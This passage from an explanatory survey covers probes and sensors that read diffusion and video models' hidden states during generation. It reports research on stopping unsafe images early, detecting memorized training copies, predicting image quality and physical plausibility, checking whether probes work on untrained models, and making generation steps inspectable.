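A hidden state here has many channels, each with a value at every position in the image. For each channel, the sensor records the mean and root mean square of the differences across positions. The root mean square measures size regardless of sign, so it preserves differences that cancel out in the mean. For example, differences of +2, −2, +2 and −2 have a mean of 0 but a root mean square of 2. The sensor collects these summaries at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, compresses them to 128 numbers and applies a linear probe. It then either stops the generation or lets it continue unchanged.

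Each generator and each kind of content had its own probe, trained on 144 examples of nudity or violence and 256 harmless ones. The training data contained no prompts designed to evade filters, but several of the test sets did. At a 5% false positive rate, the sensor caught an average of 92% to 96% of unsafe prompts on five generators. Its worst result in the main comparison was 78%, on one set of evasive prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Using step 5 alone, the sensor caught 88% of the nudity prompts and 85% of the violent ones.

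The same tests included the detector from *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025), which reads the network's noise estimate at each step. Its average detection rate was 4 to 16 percentage points lower, depending on the generator, so the hidden states seem to contain useful information that the noise estimate lacks. *FlowGuard* (2026) instead converts the unfinished latent into a rough picture for a safety classifier to inspect.

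It is less clear whether the sensor detects anything about the image beyond what is in the prompt. The researchers count a dangerous prompt as positive even if the image would have been harmless. The prompt classifiers they tested did much worse, averaging 25% to 43%, but these were existing general-purpose tools. A linear probe on the prompt's own encoding, trained on the same 400 examples, would be a fairer comparison.

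False alarms are the main practical difficulty. The sensor wrongly stopped some harmless prompts that closely resemble unsafe ones (5.3% with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium), even after training on 200 prompts from the same benchmark. If 1% of a service's requests were unsafe, only about one in six of the images stopped at the 5% setting would be unsafe. Stopping at step 15 saves 61% to 72% of the generation time, but only for the images that the sensor stops.

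### Copied training images and poor ones

A diffusion model sometimes reproduces an image from its training data almost exactly. In *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in a small model that generates images without prompts. One of their measures is the standard deviation of the channels' highest values in a hidden state. For four channels, maxima of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give 0, while maxima of 4, 0, 0 and 0 give about 1.7. A recurrent network tracks this number from step to step and estimates the chance that the final image will be a copy.

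Checking at all 18 steps creates 18 chances of a false alarm. To account for this, the researchers take the highest score from each harmless run and set one threshold using those maxima, as the law firm did with its memos. For a 5% limit on false alarms, 19 harmless runs are enough in principle. Allowing each step an eighteenth of the permitted rate would require at least 359, and would be too strict because neighbouring steps tend to give false alarms on the same images.

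The second method caught 99.6% of copied images, with false alarms on 5.0% of the others. The average noise level at the alarm was one the sampler passes before its eighth step. But the test was easy, because it excluded every image of intermediate similarity to the training data and used a model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures. Detecting copies may not require hidden states. *Broken Memories* (2026) reports an AUROC above 0.999 using only the size of the changes to the latent between steps, though on a different test.

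Other sensors try to predict whether an image will be any good. Guo, Wei and Jing (2026), in *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, trained small networks to read hidden states 20% of the way through generation and predict the scores that automatic judges would give the finished image. For ImageReward, a judge trained on human preferences, the rank correlation was 0.99. A service could start five images and finish only the most promising, at a cost of

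$$0.2 + 0.8 \times \tfrac{1}{5} = 0.36$$

of the cost of finishing all five. With Stable Diffusion 2, choosing this way raised the average ImageReward score from 0.49 to 1.59. Scores from judges that the sensor hadn't been trained to predict rose as well, which is some protection against the sensor exploiting one judge's quirks. Nobody asked people to rate the chosen images, however. As with choosing among drafts of a memo, the selection changes what the user receives.

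Readings taken this early may miss some visible flaws. *Temporal Score Analysis for Understanding and Correcting Diffusion Artifacts* (2025) traces distorted regions mainly to abnormal changes in the middle phase of generation. To detect missing objects, *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models* (2026) combines a prediction of the finished image with attention maps, which show where each word of the prompt affects the image. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) also uses early attention maps, which were visibly scattered when the final image was poor.

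### Physics in video, and a scene with a known state

A generated video can look realistic and still contain physical errors, such as a ball falling upwards. Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026), in *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, tested whether such errors can be detected from a video model's hidden states. They took videos made by several other models and rated by people for physical plausibility, added noise, and ran them through the video model CogVideoX-2B. The best linear probe on the hidden states had an AUROC of only 0.638, against 0.537 for a probe on the noisy video itself.

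The videos' origin was a serious confounder, because the hidden states clustered by generator. Within single generators, the AUROC ranged from 0.534 to 0.712. Probes trained on one generator and tested on another averaged 0.538, close to chance. Even with these weak probes, the researchers saved time by starting four videos and using probe scores to drop two and then one more at successive checkpoints. This matched the physical consistency of finishing all four and choosing the best, in 37% less time. Their other method steers the video towards a higher probe score and so changes the output.

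Human ratings of plausibility are a vague target. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, built an artificial world, Rayworld, where the truth is known exactly. Two discs move at constant speed across a flat area, and an observer sees them only as a line of 128 brightness values. The researchers trained a transformer, rather than a diffusion model, to predict the next line from the earlier ones. They then trained probes to recover eight numbers, the position and velocity of each disc. The table shows the share of variance the probes explained, including for a version where discs vanish for up to 12 frames.

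| What the probe reads | Linear probe | Small neural network | Linear probe, vanishing discs | Small neural network, vanishing discs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The observed lines | 0.305 | 0.885 | 0.216 | 0.809 |
| An untrained transformer | 0.738 | 0.945 | 0.608 | 0.870 |
| The trained transformer | 0.872 | 0.973 | 0.907 | 0.979 |

A neural-network probe for the discs' positions scores 0.973 on the trained model and 0.945 on a transformer with random weights. The probe can work out most of the answer by itself, so its high score doesn't prove that the model has learned where the discs are. Training makes more difference when the discs vanish, because the model then has to carry their positions forward. Researchers who claim that a video model tracks a scene should therefore report the same probe's score on an untrained copy.

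Because the true state is known, the researchers could also check exactly how well edits to the hidden states worked. They moved one disc in the simulator, edited the transformer's hidden states to match, and scored the next predicted line from −1 (as if the disc hadn't moved) to +1 (as if it had). Edits along the probes' directions scored −0.10 and −0.16. Edits made with a separate network, which converted the simulator's state directly into a hidden state, scored +0.59. The probes' directions therefore gave little control over the disc positions, even though the positions were easy to read.

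### Making the steps readable

A developer can also redesign generation so that people can follow it without a sensor. In *Chain-of-Image Generation*, Kim, Schlesinger and colleagues (2025) had a language model split a prompt into simple instructions, such as placing grey outlines first and then painting an apple red. An image model drew a picture from the first instruction and edited it to follow each later one. A person or another model can inspect every intermediate picture and correct the next instruction.

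The researchers used an automatic judge to check whether each step did what its instruction described. The judge's score for the requested colour rose from 13 before the relevant step to 89 after it, and its score for texture rose from 9 to 75. When the researchers changed a colour in one instruction partway through, the new colour scored 85 at that step and 90 in the final image, so the visible steps do shape the result.

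This method produces different pictures from those the image model would have made in one go, so it is not passive sensing. On three standard tests of whether images match complex prompts, the overall score rose on two (from 89.9 to 94.8 and from 84.2 to 85.1) and fell on the third (from 86.4 to 82.9). The computation inside each edit is still as hard to follow as before, and monitoring it would require a sensor that reads the image model's hidden states.
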